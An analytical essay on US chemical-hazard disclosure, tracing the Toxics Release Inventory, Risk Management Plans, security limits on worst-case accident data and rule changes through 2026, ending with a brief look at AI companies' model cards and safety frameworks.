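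The test is limited because a ZIP code is a big area, and Bui and Mayer accept that they might have found a larger effect among the homes closest to a plant. Residents may also have already known that a plant was dirty, trusted EPA to keep its pollution within safe limits, or cared about the releases but been unable to tell from a figure in pounds how much danger they were in. Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, used later data and found that additional TRI information did make households revise their beliefs about local pollution. The Massachusetts result counts against a broad local reaction in the programme's first years, when reported releases were falling fast, but given Sanders's finding, it is too strong to say that residents ignore the TRI.

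Bui and Mayer also found no connection between the declines in releases and local characteristics that would make it easier for residents to organise. Releases did fall more in areas with expensive homes and in areas that had started with high releases. Massachusetts lost almost a third of its manufacturing jobs between 1988 and 1992, so some of the pollution probably disappeared because factories were closing or making less.

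### How far to trust the reported figures

Companies report their own releases to the TRI, often estimating rather than measuring them. Bui describes data full of errors, from wrong addresses to totals smaller than the sum of their parts. There was no uniform reporting standard, and no quality assurance until the 1996 reporting year. EPA's later checks covered only about 50 plants at a time. Researchers often leave out the 1987 figures because they consider them unreliable.

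The early numbers may have been too high, which would make some of the later decline false. Honest mistakes could go in either direction, but a company unsure of its releases had reason to overstate them in its first report, because admitting later that it had understated them would bring bad publicity. It could then refine its method and announce an improvement. In the Massachusetts sample, reported releases fell by almost 40 percent in a single year, which seems very quick for physical changes to factories. Bui and Mayer note that the areas with the highest first reports also had the largest later declines, which is what overreporting would produce, though a real clean-up of the worst plants would look much the same.

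The headline figure also adds together chemicals of very different toxicity, counting a pound of acetone the same as a pound of mercury. A company can therefore greatly reduce its total by cutting emissions of a relatively mild chemical. Doshi and colleagues found that large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones. Public pressure to lower a published total can thus reduce it without making people correspondingly safer.

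Taken together, the studies make it likely that the TRI reduced toxic releases somewhat. They don't support crediting it with the whole 43 percent, and nobody has a good estimate of its share.

### Decisions that companies notice

Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure generally works only if the people who receive the information can use it in decisions they already make, and those decisions change as a result. The company must then notice the change and have a reason to respond by reducing the risk. If either side doesn't act, even accurate, public information may have no effect.

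Food labels fit this account easily, because shoppers see them when choosing what to buy and manufacturers notice when sales fall. People living near a factory make no similar everyday decision in which they would consider how many pounds of toluene it releases. The closest is buying or selling a house, but even then the second step, a response from the manufacturer, is missing. Bui and Mayer observe that a manufacturer may not care if nearby homes lose value, and that cheaper land could even help it expand. The weak results for house prices are what one would expect from this account.

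Other users were in a better position to use the data. Journalists could rank the polluters in their area, and the Los Angeles Times printed a list of "Leaders in Toxic Releases" with the companies' names and addresses. Bui and Mayer counted more than 430 stories about the TRI in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995. Investors trade shares every day, and executives watch the price. State officials' jobs include writing pollution rules, which a refinery can't ignore. The promises some executives made before the first filings suggest that company managers used the data too.

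The TRI therefore supports the account, but the residents for whom Congress named the law were probably not the users who mattered most. The law still works if residents end up breathing cleaner air, but that benefit depends on journalists and officials staying interested in a place. Areas without a local newspaper or an active state government may get less from the same data.

The account has its own weakness, because it can explain almost any result afterwards. If releases fall, one can usually find some user whose decisions might have mattered, and if they don't, one can say that nobody came to use the information routinely. It is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a new disclosure law in advance, namely who will use the information, in which decision, and how the company will notice.

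### Routine releases and rare accidents

Almost everything above concerns routine pollution, and the TRI is usable in large part because such pollution recurs. A factory releases some toluene every year, so a journalist can compare this year's figure with last year's, and a manager who cuts it by a third can point to the result.

Accidents like the one at Bhopal don't produce a yearly figure. If one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance, the first has a 99 percent chance of avoiding disaster over ten years, and the second still has a chance of about 90 percent. Their records will most likely be identical, so investors and newspapers could learn very little from them, even though the second plant is ten times as dangerous.

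The Toxics Release Inventory doesn't measure the risk of an accident, because a tank that has never leaked adds nothing to a plant's reported releases. In a normal year, a well-sealed store of a deadly gas reports smaller releases than a paint shop that gives off solvent fumes. The inventories under section 312 are more informative because they record how much of a chemical is on site, but they don't estimate how likely a leak is or how far the gas would travel. Congress tried to fill part of that gap in 1990 with a separate law that led to Risk Management Plans.

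Evidence that disclosure reduced routine pollution therefore doesn't automatically apply to accidents. The quantities of chemicals on site could substitute for an accident count, because a plant can reduce them and outsiders can see that it has. For most accident information, though, the Act relies on its use in emergency planning, which requires a local body to do the planning.

### Committees that no longer meet

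That body is often missing. In October 2021, EPA sent questions to every state commission, and its *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions* reports answers from all 50 states and two territories. The commissions counted 2,554 active LEPCs, listed another 635 as inactive, and didn't know the status of 601. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the accident-prevention rules, cites these results as a 2023 survey and combines the last two groups into about 1,236 inactive or unknown committees, almost a third of the total.

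The committees of unknown status in this figure may be working well, and some states may have been unable to reach theirs during the pandemic. The number of LEPCs has fallen from more than 4,000 shortly after the Act, but partly because of mergers, including one state's merger of ten committees into a single statewide one. A 1994 survey of 1,151 LEPCs, described by EPA, had already found that 21 percent were inactive or defunct, disproportionately in rural and less-populated counties. The surveys used different methods, so the two percentages can't establish a trend.

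The state commissions reported that 327 LEPCs had no emergency plan of any kind, and they didn't know what plan, if any, 451 others had. Most of the remainder had included chemical accidents in a general plan that also covered hazards such as floods. That can be sensible for a small town if the plan really deals with chemicals.

The main reason is that Congress gave states and localities these duties without dedicated funds. About 23 states told EPA they had no operating budget for them. Several said the lack of funding made people see the law as unimportant. Some also found it hard to keep a committee going when releases are infrequent, so a long period without accidents can weaken preparations for them.

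When a local emergency planning committee stops meeting, a chlorine factory's inventory can still reach the fire department and the state commission. This duplication is a strength of the Act, because firefighters may know about the chlorine even if nobody has planned an evacuation. But a few states told EPA that they only collected the inventories and couldn't afford to analyse them. Others didn't know which facilities should be filing. Thirty-two states had no process for finding facilities that had never reported. One state sent people to drive around looking for tanks and drums, and brought 120 new facilities into compliance.

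Few residents seem to request the information the commissions hold. In 2020, eight states received no public requests, eleven received between one and five, and the most any state received was 600. These figures exclude requests made directly to LEPCs, and 2020 was an unusual year, but they are still very low for a country where about 663,000 facilities file inventories, some 108,000 of them for extremely hazardous substances. Only two states reported that people could read the filings on a state website.

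EPA doesn't receive the inventories, so it can't use its own files to do the work of a missing committee. The agency says it therefore can't determine whether communities with inactive local emergency planning committees (LEPCs) have chemical hazards nearby.

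## Worst-case chemical accident data and the limits on publishing it, 1990 to 2023

EPA does hold files on many of the most dangerous plants, under a different law, the Clean Air Act. Section 112(r), which Congress added in 1990, requires every facility with extremely hazardous chemicals to handle them safely. Facilities that pose the greatest risk must also run an accident-prevention programme, estimate how a serious release would affect the surrounding community, and send EPA a summary, the Risk Management Plan (RMP). Congress required public access to these plans. EPA listed the chemicals in 1994 and issued the main rule in 1996, and by April 2000 about 15,000 facilities had filed.

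Each plan has an executive summary in prose and nine sections, mostly of numbers and ticked boxes, on matters such as past accidents, the prevention programme and emergency arrangements. Sections 2 to 5 hold the offsite consequence analysis (OCA), the company's estimate of how far a release would travel and how many people it could reach. For each hypothetical accident, the company gives the chemical, the quantity, the type of failure, the distance, the number of residents within that distance, and whether the area includes places such as schools or parks.

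EPA set goals in its prevention rules and let companies choose the methods, partly because it thought public access to the plans would push companies to take all reasonable precautions. Limiting access would therefore weaken the prevention programme as well as leave residents less informed.

### A tank car of chlorine

The analysis starts from a worst-case scenario, which EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), a guide for chemical distributors, defines as the release of the largest quantity of a listed substance from a single vessel or pipe that results in the greatest distance to an "endpoint". For a poisonous gas, the endpoint is a concentration in the air below which nearly everyone should be able to breathe the gas for up to an hour without serious or irreversible harm, or symptoms that would stop them from protecting themselves. For chlorine, it is 0.0087 milligrams per litre of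 air, or about three parts per million.

The scenario is deliberately pessimistic. The company can't argue that the accident is unlikely, and it doesn't have to say what could cause it. It can assume that passive protection, such as a containment wall, will work, but it can't assume the same of automatic valves or water sprays. It normally assumes a light wind and very stable air, so that the gas stays concentrated as it drifts.

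A railway tank car can hold 90 tons of chlorine. EPA's method assumes that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, so 180,000 pounds of chlorine would leave the car at 18,000 pounds a minute. For chlorine in open country, the guide's formula is:

distance in miles = 0.227 × (pounds per minute)^0.4879

The distance is about 27 miles, which the company would report as 25, the highest figure the guide uses. Different constants reduce the distance to about 13 miles in a town, where buildings stir the air and dilute the cloud.

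The company then estimates how many people live within that radius. A circle with a 13-mile radius covers about 530 square miles, so at an average of 1,000 people per square mile, the plan would report 530,000 residents. This figure isn't a forecast of casualties, because the wind would carry a real cloud in one direction and most people in the circle would probably escape it. The plan counts everyone in the circle because nobody can know the direction in advance.

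The distance is also very uncertain. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a trade blog, compared EPA's result for a 90-ton release with two editions of the chlorine industry's guidance. For a concentration of three parts per million, the fourth edition gave a distance of nearly 42 miles and the sixth about a third of a mile. There are almost no measurements from real accidents at long distances to show which model is more accurate.

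If the worst case could reach the public, the company must also analyse a more likely accident, called an alternative scenario, such as the failure of a transfer hose. The company chooses most of the details and can assume that sprays and automatic valves work. This scenario is usually a better basis for an emergency plan than the worst case, although the company has some room to choose a mild accident.

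### The FBI's objection and the Act of 1999

EPA designed the plans as an electronic form that could feed a public database, and many members of its advisory committee recommended putting the database on the internet. The FBI learned of the idea in December 1997. Over the next year, the FBI and the intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could search for an American plant to attack without leaving a record. EPA agreed to leave sections 2 to 5 out of the plans it posted.

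The Freedom of Information Act might still have required EPA to give the full database, in electronic form, to anyone who asked, and the recipient could then have posted it online. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) ruled this out on 5 August 1999, more than two years before the attacks of September 2001.

The Act exempted the OCA sections from freedom-of-information requests for a year, and permanently if the government issued rules on access within that time. The rules had to be based on two assessments. President Clinton assigned the Justice Department to assess how much putting the data online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and EPA to assess how far disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. The Act also removed propane and other flammable substances from the programme where a site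 used them, or a retailer sold them, as fuel.

To give residents something in return, Congress required most facilities to hold a public meeting within 180 days to explain their plan, including a summary of the OCA, and then to certify to the director of the FBI that they had done so. Small businesses could post a summary instead. This was the closest the American programme came to the active disclosure that Seveso III requires, but it happened only once. According to EPA's early information, very few people attended, even when invited individually. Companies had more success when they took the information to places people already went, such as a shopping mall.

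### What compiled data would add for an attacker

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause an industrial chemical release was "real and credible". Chemical weapons are difficult to make, so a terrorist might think it easier to blow open a tank of toxic chemicals. Law enforcement had stopped two such plots in the United States in the previous two years. Nobody had succeeded there, but foreign armies and terrorist groups had caused releases elsewhere. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research group, used a 1995 attack by Serbian forces on a fertiliser plant in Kutina, Croatia, as an example in its own study of such attacks.

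The Justice Department accepted that some of the offsite consequence analysis (OCA) data was already public. Some companies had included the distances a worst-case release could reach in their executive summaries, which were online, and a person with technical knowledge could calculate others. But the department was concerned that a complete database would be "one-stop shopping" for an attacker, who could anonymously compare 15,000 sites and choose the one where a release would do the most damage.

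The department ranked the data by how much it would help with that choice. It considered the most dangerous data to be the distance, the number of residents, the schools and other public places within reach, and any map. The chemical's name, the quantity and the type of failure were less sensitive but an appreciable risk. It was least worried about the descriptions of safety equipment.

A plant's neighbour would want much the same items that the department put at the top of its list. But a household only needs data on the few plants whose accidents could reach it, while someone comparing targets needs data on plants across the country. In principle, a government could give people the local data while making the national collection hard to assemble.

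The two agencies received 68 comments on the rules they proposed on this basis, from companies, journalists, environmental groups, emergency planners and others. EPA published the agencies' replies with the final rule. One commenter pointed out that a terrorist could also use baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities, which were freely available online. The agencies answered that OCA data is more detailed and that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, can itself be used as a weapon. This distinction is fair, but it supports guarding the plants as much as restricting the data.

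Other commenters questioned the Justice Department's examples because the criminals in the American cases had personal knowledge of the plants they targeted, and the foreign cases the commenters disputed came from the war in Bosnia. The agencies replied that the examples showed such releases were possible and that criminals in the United States had considered causing them. That is true, but none of them shows an attacker choosing a target from published data. The department's conclusion about the database was an expert judgement about what an attacker would find useful. The judgement is plausible, and direct evidence could hardly have existed before the data was public, but nobody could say how much publication would increase the risk.

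Facilities in EPA's programme reported about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and led 221,000 to evacuate or shelter. The agency concluded that publishing the scenarios would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly. Its main evidence was the Toxics Release Inventory. EPA had found that factories named by newspapers among the worst polluters cut their emissions by more than other factories did. This held even for named factories with relatively low emissions, so the difference wasn't simply due to the largest polluters having the most to cut.

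Several commenters said the comparison was invalid because the inventory records releases that companies expect to make, while a worst-case scenario is hypothetical. EPA replied that it was comparing how people use data that is easy to find and understand. That doesn't fully answer the objection, but a worst-case scenario does give managers a distance they can reduce, for example by using a smaller tank. Some commenters suggested that many companies had already cut their stocks of hazardous chemicals to stay out of the programme. If they were right, companies can cut these stocks to avoid the cost of regulation, but that doesn't show they would do so to avoid bad publicity.

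The agencies admitted they couldn't estimate how many deaths either choice would cause or prevent. They chose caution because an attacker would try to do as much damage as possible, and because the danger would begin as soon as the data was online, while any safety improvements would take time.

On this evidence, keeping a national database that anyone could search anonymously off the internet was reasonable. The case for making it hard for residents to learn about nearby plants was much weaker. The agencies themselves agreed that such information can help a community prepare for a release, whether accidental or caused by an attack.

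### Ten plants a month

The final rule of August 2000 kept the scenarios available on paper, under supervision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) requires at least 50 reading rooms across the United States and its territories. The government set up 55, according to a 2025 notice in the Federal Register. Visitors show photo identification and sign in. They may read the OCA sections and take notes, but they can't photocopy or remove the pages.

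Each person can see the data for up to ten facilities anywhere in the country in a calendar month. The regulation in force in August 2026 still set this monthly limit, although some accounts give it as ten a year. At ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read the data for 15,000 facilities, and a group of 25 would need five. The limit is much less of an obstacle to someone with a shortlist. The agencies expected the identity check to deter criminals who had one, because criminals prefer to hide their activities.

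The limit of ten doesn't apply to local plants. People who show proof of where they live or work can read the data for every facility in their Local Emergency Planning Committee's district, and for any facility outside the district whose "vulnerable zone" extends into it. The vulnerable zone is the circle from the chlorine example, centred on the plant, with the distance to the endpoint as its radius.

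People first have to find out whether they live in such a zone. The regulation created an online service for this, the vulnerable zone indicator, which is also available by phone or post. It tells people whether an address might be inside one or more zones, but doesn't name the plants. Anyone who gets a positive answer has to ask an official agency which plants are involved, then go to a reading room. Some rooms require an appointment at least three days ahead, according to the EPA and Department of Justice fact sheet *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000).

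EPA already had reason to think that few people would do all this. It had found in its own assessment that local committees received only about 3,500 requests a year for information on hazardous chemicals, although some 560,000 facilities had to report to them. By contrast, Scorecard, an Environmental Defense Fund website that ranked polluters using Toxics Release Inventory data, was getting more than half a million page views a month. One visitor can view many pages, so these figures overstate the difference, but it is still very large.

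The regulation allows some of the OCA data online, including the wind speed, type of terrain, computer model and safety equipment assumed in a scenario. Residents cannot look up online how far the gas would travel or how many people it could reach.

Officials may tell residents what the data show, because the 1999 Act restricts only the release of sections 2 to 5 of the plan and any EPA database made from them. A firefighter may tell a neighbour, in conversation or in a letter, how far a release could travel and how many residents live within that distance, but may not hand over a copy of the pages. EPA's *Security Notice* (2013), which officials receive with the data, warns that a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 for an individual or $10,000 for an organisation. Each facility counts as a separate offence, with total fines capped at $1 million a year, and the Act rules out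 prison.

This distinction made officials nervous. EPA found in 2000 that many wouldn't discuss the data, or even obtain it, for fear of accidentally disclosing something, although doing so wasn't a crime. The final rule tried to reassure them, and it encourages local committees to let anyone read the OCA sections for nearby plants without checking identification or keeping a record. But a committee that has stopped meeting can't do this, so residents have to hope that another local agency or the state commission will.

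The restrictions also affect campaigns and lawsuits. Officials may rank facilities by their scenarios and share the list among themselves, but they may not publish a statewide or national ranking, which would be the accident equivalent of the newspapers' lists of the largest polluters. In a lawsuit over an accident, officials may give the restricted pages to a private party only if it owns or operates the facility. An injured neighbour would have to get the information another way, such as by visiting a reading room.

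None of these limits binds private citizens. Someone who copied the figures by hand could legally put them on a website. A company may publish its own scenarios, and a state may publish data it has collected under its own law. In the newspaper opinion piece *Internet, EPA and Terrorism?*, Logomasini complained that Congress had failed to ban everyone from posting the data and that the agencies' rule "may well ensure Internet posting". The Justice Department had considered handwritten notes and thought them a smaller risk, because they take a long time to compile and readers have less reason to trust them than a government document.

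### After September 2001

The reading rooms opened in 2001. After the attacks that September, EPA also took the rest of the plans off its website, including the accident histories and prevention programmes that the FBI had accepted being online. EPA now provides those parts on request. In 2004 it also stopped requiring companies to describe the consequences of an accident in their executive summaries. The 1999 Act had left the summaries unrestricted, so residents lost one of the easier ways to learn what an accident at a plant could do.

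The attacks made it much harder to dismiss the Justice Department's warning that terrorists wanted to kill large numbers of people. But they didn't show whether publishing accident scenarios would help terrorists do that, or that publishing a plant's accident history was dangerous. The withdrawal therefore went further than the evidence in the 2000 assessment supported, because the assessment had singled out particular parts of the OCA.

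The 1999 Act required the Justice Department to review how vulnerable chemical plants were to attack and to send Congress preliminary findings by August 2000. The department missed that deadline, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Public Still At Risk of Chemical Plant Attack* (2002). The centre also cited a Washington Post report on a study in which the Army surgeon general concluded that an attack on a toxic chemical plant in a densely populated area could kill or injure as many as 2.4 million people, twice the earlier government estimates.

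Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at chemical plants in 2006, and the programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began the next year. *Chemical Facility Security* (Shea, 2013), a report for Congress, describes how it worked. Facilities with more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals sent information to the department, which decided which were high-risk and sorted those into four tiers. High-risk facilities had to assess their weak points, write a security plan and carry it out. The department could fine a facility that didn't comply and eventually order it to close.

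The public had almost no part in this. The documents, including plants' security plans, belonged to a new category, "Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information", which was exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. Courts had to treat them as classified, and the department alone decided who could see them. Congress also barred outsiders from suing to enforce the rules, so neighbours who suspected that a plant was neglecting its security could not take the operator to court.

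It makes sense to keep a plant's security plan secret, because it describes weak points in detail that are of little use to a household deciding whether to stay indoors. But residents who can't check a plant's security depend entirely on the regulator, which in this case was slow. By April 2013, six years after the rules appeared, only 40 facilities had completed the process, from submitting information to having the department inspect and approve their security measures. The law also exempted water and wastewater works, some of which store large amounts of chlorine. The limits on publishing accident scenarios could therefore apply to a waterworks that didn't have to meet these security standards.

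In 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse, and the department lost its power to enforce the security plans. The restrictions on accident scenarios had no expiry date and remained in force.

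## Who counts as the public in US accident-prevention rules, 2013 to 2026

For years after 2001, EPA kept Risk Management Plans off the internet, including even the unrestricted parts, such as chemical names and accident histories. Since 2017 the agency has issued three rules and proposed a fourth on who can get this kind of information and from whom.

### Any member of the public

On 17 April 2013, a fertiliser plant exploded in West, Texas. That August, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve safety at chemical plants, and EPA's *Final Amendments to the Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* traces the agency's new rule to that order. EPA published the rule on 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump took office.

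Under the 2017 rule, anyone could ask a company for specified information about the hazardous chemicals at its plant, and the company had 45 days to supply it. Companies had to announce that the information was available, for example on their websites, and to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident. EPA had modest evidence for the benefits, citing two studies indicating that information about local chemical stocks helps property prices reflect the risk and communities direct resources to emergency preparation.

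Trade associations, a coalition of companies, and Louisiana and ten other states petitioned EPA to reconsider the rule. The agency postponed it until February 2019. A federal appeals court struck down the postponement in August 2018, but by then EPA had proposed a replacement. Most of the rule's key provisions never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

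The replacement, published in December 2019, removed the companies' duty to answer requests. EPA had concluded that improving compliance at a subset of facilities would be a better approach. It also said the 2017 rule had "underweighted security concerns" about disclosure. Much of the information was already public somewhere, but EPA argued that the rule would gather it online, where people could read it anonymously and understand a plant's vulnerabilities more fully.

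This argument came from the Justice Department's 2000 assessment, which was about putting accident scenarios on the internet. The 2017 rule differed because each company would have answered requests about its own plants. Anyone who wanted national data would have had to contact about 12,000 facilities, unless the companies chose to post their answers. EPA kept the public meeting, so residents' only new chance to question a company came after an accident.

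### Six miles from the fence

The 2024 rule restored the right to request information, but only for people with a connection to the area. EPA first proposed limiting this right to residents within six miles of a plant. The final rule also covers people who work in that area or spend significant time there, for example by volunteering or visiting family (EPA, 2024).

eCFR's *Subpart H—Other Requirements*, the government's online copy of the regulation, still contained this text in July 2026. The company must supply the names of the regulated substances, their safety data sheets, five years of accident history, contacts for local emergency organisations and a list of coming emergency exercises, without the dates. The information must also be available in other languages commonly spoken nearby. The company has 45 days to reply, the same deadline that officials have for requests to see chemical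 inventories under the 1986 law.

The company must also disclose certain safety recommendations that it declined, with its reasons. These are of little use to a household during a gas leak, but they would be valuable to a campaign. EPA expected that "community pressure and oversight" might lead companies to improve their safety. The list doesn't include how far a release could travel. To learn that, residents still have to visit a federal reading room or find an official or company willing to tell them.

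People who request information must show that they qualify. EPA suggested a utility bill for residents and a pay stub for workers, and let companies decide what would prove that someone regularly visits a sister nearby. The company checks the proof and keeps a record of each requester for five years. EPA saw an advantage in companies knowing who had their information, but the arrangement could discourage a worried employee, who would have to give their name to their employer. One commenter warned that some people living near plants have no home address or documents to prove where they live.

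EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are six miles or less. Almost all the distances for flammable chemicals are under one mile. A six-mile radius around a single point covers about 113 square miles. The rule measures from the plant's fence, so for a site one mile square the area is about 138 square miles, including the site itself. Measuring from the fence also avoids revealing where inside the plant a release could start.

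The 90 percent figure is a share of scenarios, so the share of people left out could be much larger than 10 percent. A circle's area grows with the square of its radius, so a few very long distances can account for most of the land at risk. Suppose nine plants each have a worst-case distance of three miles and a tenth plant has a distance of 25 miles, which is what EPA's method gives for a full tank car of chlorine in open country. The six-mile limit fully covers the circles around nine of the ten plants. But the ten circles add up to about 2,200 square miles, and about 1,850 of those, or 83 percent, are more than six miles from the plant. The actual share of people left out depends on the real distances and on where people live.

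A Philadelphia refinery that exploded in 2019 had a plan describing a worst-case release of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, in which the cloud could travel more than seven miles and affect more than a million people. The description comes from a news report quoted in *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), which the environmental law group Earthjustice submitted with eleven other organisations. Under the 2024 rule, people at the far edge of that zone could have had no right to request information from the refinery.

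The limit also excludes people who are in no danger but could use the information well, such as a journalist in the state capital or an engineer comparing one company's plants. They would need a local resident to get it for them. Industry commenters complained that nothing would stop residents from sharing what they received. EPA answered that assembling a national database this way would take a difficult, coordinated effort by people near every plant.

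Somebody five miles from a propane tank can ask for information about it even if no fire or explosion there could reach them. Setting each plant's limit at its own worst-case distance would match the danger better. But the company would then have to disclose that distance, which is one of the figures the 1999 Act was meant to keep off the internet.

### A public website, with and without a map

When EPA finished the 2024 rule, it also launched the RMP Public Data Tool, a website with a map and most of the information in the plans apart from the accident scenarios. It had a legal reason to do so, because the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to post records that people have requested three or more times and are likely to request again.

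The website weakened EPA's case for the six-mile limit. The agency had defended the 2024 rule as secure partly because it created no central database and allowed no anonymous access, but the website provided a central database with anonymous access. While it was online, a journalist in another state could look up much of the information that a company could refuse to give them.

In March 2025, under the second Trump administration, EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and in April it took the website down. Earthjustice says industry trade groups had asked for this and that EPA didn't consult the public. In *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research*, a comment for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), Chernila and Pacenza (2026) point to a March 2026 explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, whose plan was no longer online for neighbours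 or first responders to consult. The example doesn't establish that the plan's absence from the web changed anything that day. Local officials had other ways to get the plan, though residents had lost the easiest one.

EPA still made the database public, without the accident scenarios, by posting it in April 2026 in its online reading room for freedom-of-information requests. Earthjustice used it to count accidents. An organisation with lawyers and analysts can find and use a file like that more easily than a person who wants to know what is stored nearby.

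EPA's proposed rule of 24 February 2026 would restore the website and make it a legal requirement, but companies would no longer have to answer requests. The site would show each plant's regulated substances, safety data sheets, accident history, emergency arrangements and scheduled exercises. Users could search only by county or facility name, and there would be no map. Companies would no longer have to disclose the safety recommendations they declined or provide translations.

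This definition of the public is very broad in one respect, since anyone in the world could use the website without proving where they live. But people could no longer require the company to answer questions that the website didn't. EPA suggests they contact the Local Emergency Planning Committee (LEPC), although almost a third of these committees are inactive or of unknown status. In 2024 the agency rejected leaving disclosure to the committees, noting that 10 percent of active facilities had given no information about an LEPC in their plans.

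Removing the map seems likely to hinder ordinary residents more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Residents could still use a county search to find plants they hadn't known about, as EPA says, but they would have to work out where each plant on the list was, and anyone living near a county line would need to search the neighbouring county too. An attacker could search one county after another or use the database in the online reading room.

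EPA also asked for views on two alternatives, running the website voluntarily or taking it down permanently. The agency had acknowledged in 2022 that withholding the data might violate the Freedom of Information Act.

### Security and cost

EPA estimates that the 2024 information duties cost companies $12.8 million a year. Chernila and Pacenza divide this by the 11,510 facilities registered in 2023 and get $1,112 per facility, which they call negligible next to the billions that some of the companies earn. The comparison is less convincing for small firms. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, points out in its comment that some facilities have five or fewer employees, and that even federal agencies rarely pay for translation. Still, the information duties account for only about 5 percent of the savings EPA expects from the whole proposal. In 2024 the agency had called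 the burden of supplying the information "minimal", because companies already had to compile it for other purposes.

The Heritage Foundation also argues that companies shouldn't bear this cost at all, because the Freedom of Information Act puts the duty to disclose on the government. Heritage is right about that Act, but EPA also based the 2024 duty on the Clean Air Act, which requires public access to the plans.

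EPA says in the proposal that it knows of no new data linking the publication of sensitive plan information to more crime or deliberate releases. It also cites the Toxics Release Inventory as evidence that the government can publish information about plants and chemicals without adding to security risks. These statements support having a website, but they make removing the map harder to justify.

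The most direct evidence that either side cites on attacks is a 2021 study in which researchers tried to compile a database of deliberate acts against chemical plants. They found 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. Excluding transport and pipelines, they found no terrorist attacks in North America since the 1970s. Chernila and Pacenza use this finding to argue that EPA's fears have no basis. They want the agency to restore the full website or produce "irrefutable evidence" that it would do more harm than good.

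That standard is too high, because attacks are so rare that nobody could meet it. The Heritage Foundation objects that the study included only attacks that had happened, and that much of what the government knows about threats isn't public. EPA had conceded in 2024 that existing safeguards might explain the lack of attacks, and that no data existed to show whether published information had contributed to past ones. The website's year online can't settle the matter either, because after decades without a terrorist attack on a North American chemical plant, another year without one would be expected whether or not the website increased the risk.

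Bridget Bean and Trevar Kolodny, who wrote the Heritage Foundation's comment, worked at the federal agency that oversaw security at chemical plants, and Bean was its acting director in early 2025. They cite the 2021 ransomware attack that led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut its pipelines for six days, and Iranian hackers who defaced control equipment at water plants in Pennsylvania. They also say that security screening regularly identified people with terrorist ties seeking access to high-risk chemical facilities. These cases are good reasons to protect control systems and check who enters a plant, but the comment doesn't connect any of them to information from a Risk Management Plan.

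Bean and Kolodny support ending the companies' duty to answer requests, but they think EPA's replacement is more dangerous. Under the 2024 rule, an attacker comparing targets would have had to gather information plant by plant. A central website would put much of that information in one place, and Bean and Kolodny note in their comment that AI tools have made public data easier to collect and analyse. This is a reasonable objection to EPA's claim that its proposal balances access with security, because the proposal would replace scattered disclosures to identified people with a national database that people could use anonymously.

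But the comment overstates the danger by saying that a search would return the offsite consequence analysis, which the proposal keeps off the website. An attacker would learn which chemicals a plant had, but not the distances and population figures that had most worried the Justice Department.

### Whether a website prepares anyone

Accidents are far more common than attacks. When EPA issued the 2024 rule, it put the number of reportable accidents at about 100 a year. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts 113 deaths since 2004 at facilities covered by the programme, and 764,019 people who had to evacuate or shelter. These figures show that residents have reason to prepare for accidents, but they don't measure how much better residents would have done with more information.

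EPA relies on a 2020 review by Carter, Drury and Amlôt, which it says shows that informing the public before chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents makes communities better prepared. A 2025 update found that any education beforehand improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training had a greater effect.

This is decent evidence for teaching people what to do, although people who intend to act may not act correctly during a gas release. It is much weaker evidence for a searchable website, which only helps people who look for it. The findings apply better to the safety instructions that Seveso III requires authorities or companies to send out. None of the four American versions would require anyone to send instructions to every household at risk.

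Earthjustice says that many people in Philadelphia and in Superior, Wisconsin, where a refinery exploded in 2018, learned only after the emergency that they lived in a worst-case zone. A right to request information would have been little use to them, because they didn't know there was anything to ask about. One commenter raised this problem before the 2024 rule, and EPA responded by requiring companies to announce on a website, on social media or by some other public means that the information was available. The 2026 proposal would drop that requirement.

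EPA extended the comment deadline for the proposal to 11 May 2026. In October the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda still listed it as a proposed rule, so the six-mile test had not yet been repealed.

Companies calculate how far a toxic release from their plants could travel and report the distance to EPA. That gives the agency a rough idea of who could be hurt, but the rules on who is entitled to know what a plant contains have kept changing. The Obama and Biden administrations gave people a right to ask the company for that information, and the Trump administration removed the right once and has proposed to do so again.

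## What AI companies' safety frameworks and system cards tell the public

Anyone can read the safety documents on Anthropic's or OpenAI's website. Unlike American chemical companies under the 2024 rule, AI companies don't ask where their readers live. But the documents began as notes from developers to other technical people, and much of the text is still written for technical readers.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a model card with each model, a page or two describing its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. One worry at the time was face-analysis software that made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. By March 2023, when OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, these disclosures had widened to include dangers to people who might never use the model, such as the possibility that it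 could help someone make weapons.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below them. They also promised the public some transparency, but did not promise instructions for the people a model might harm.

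### What two leading developers publish now

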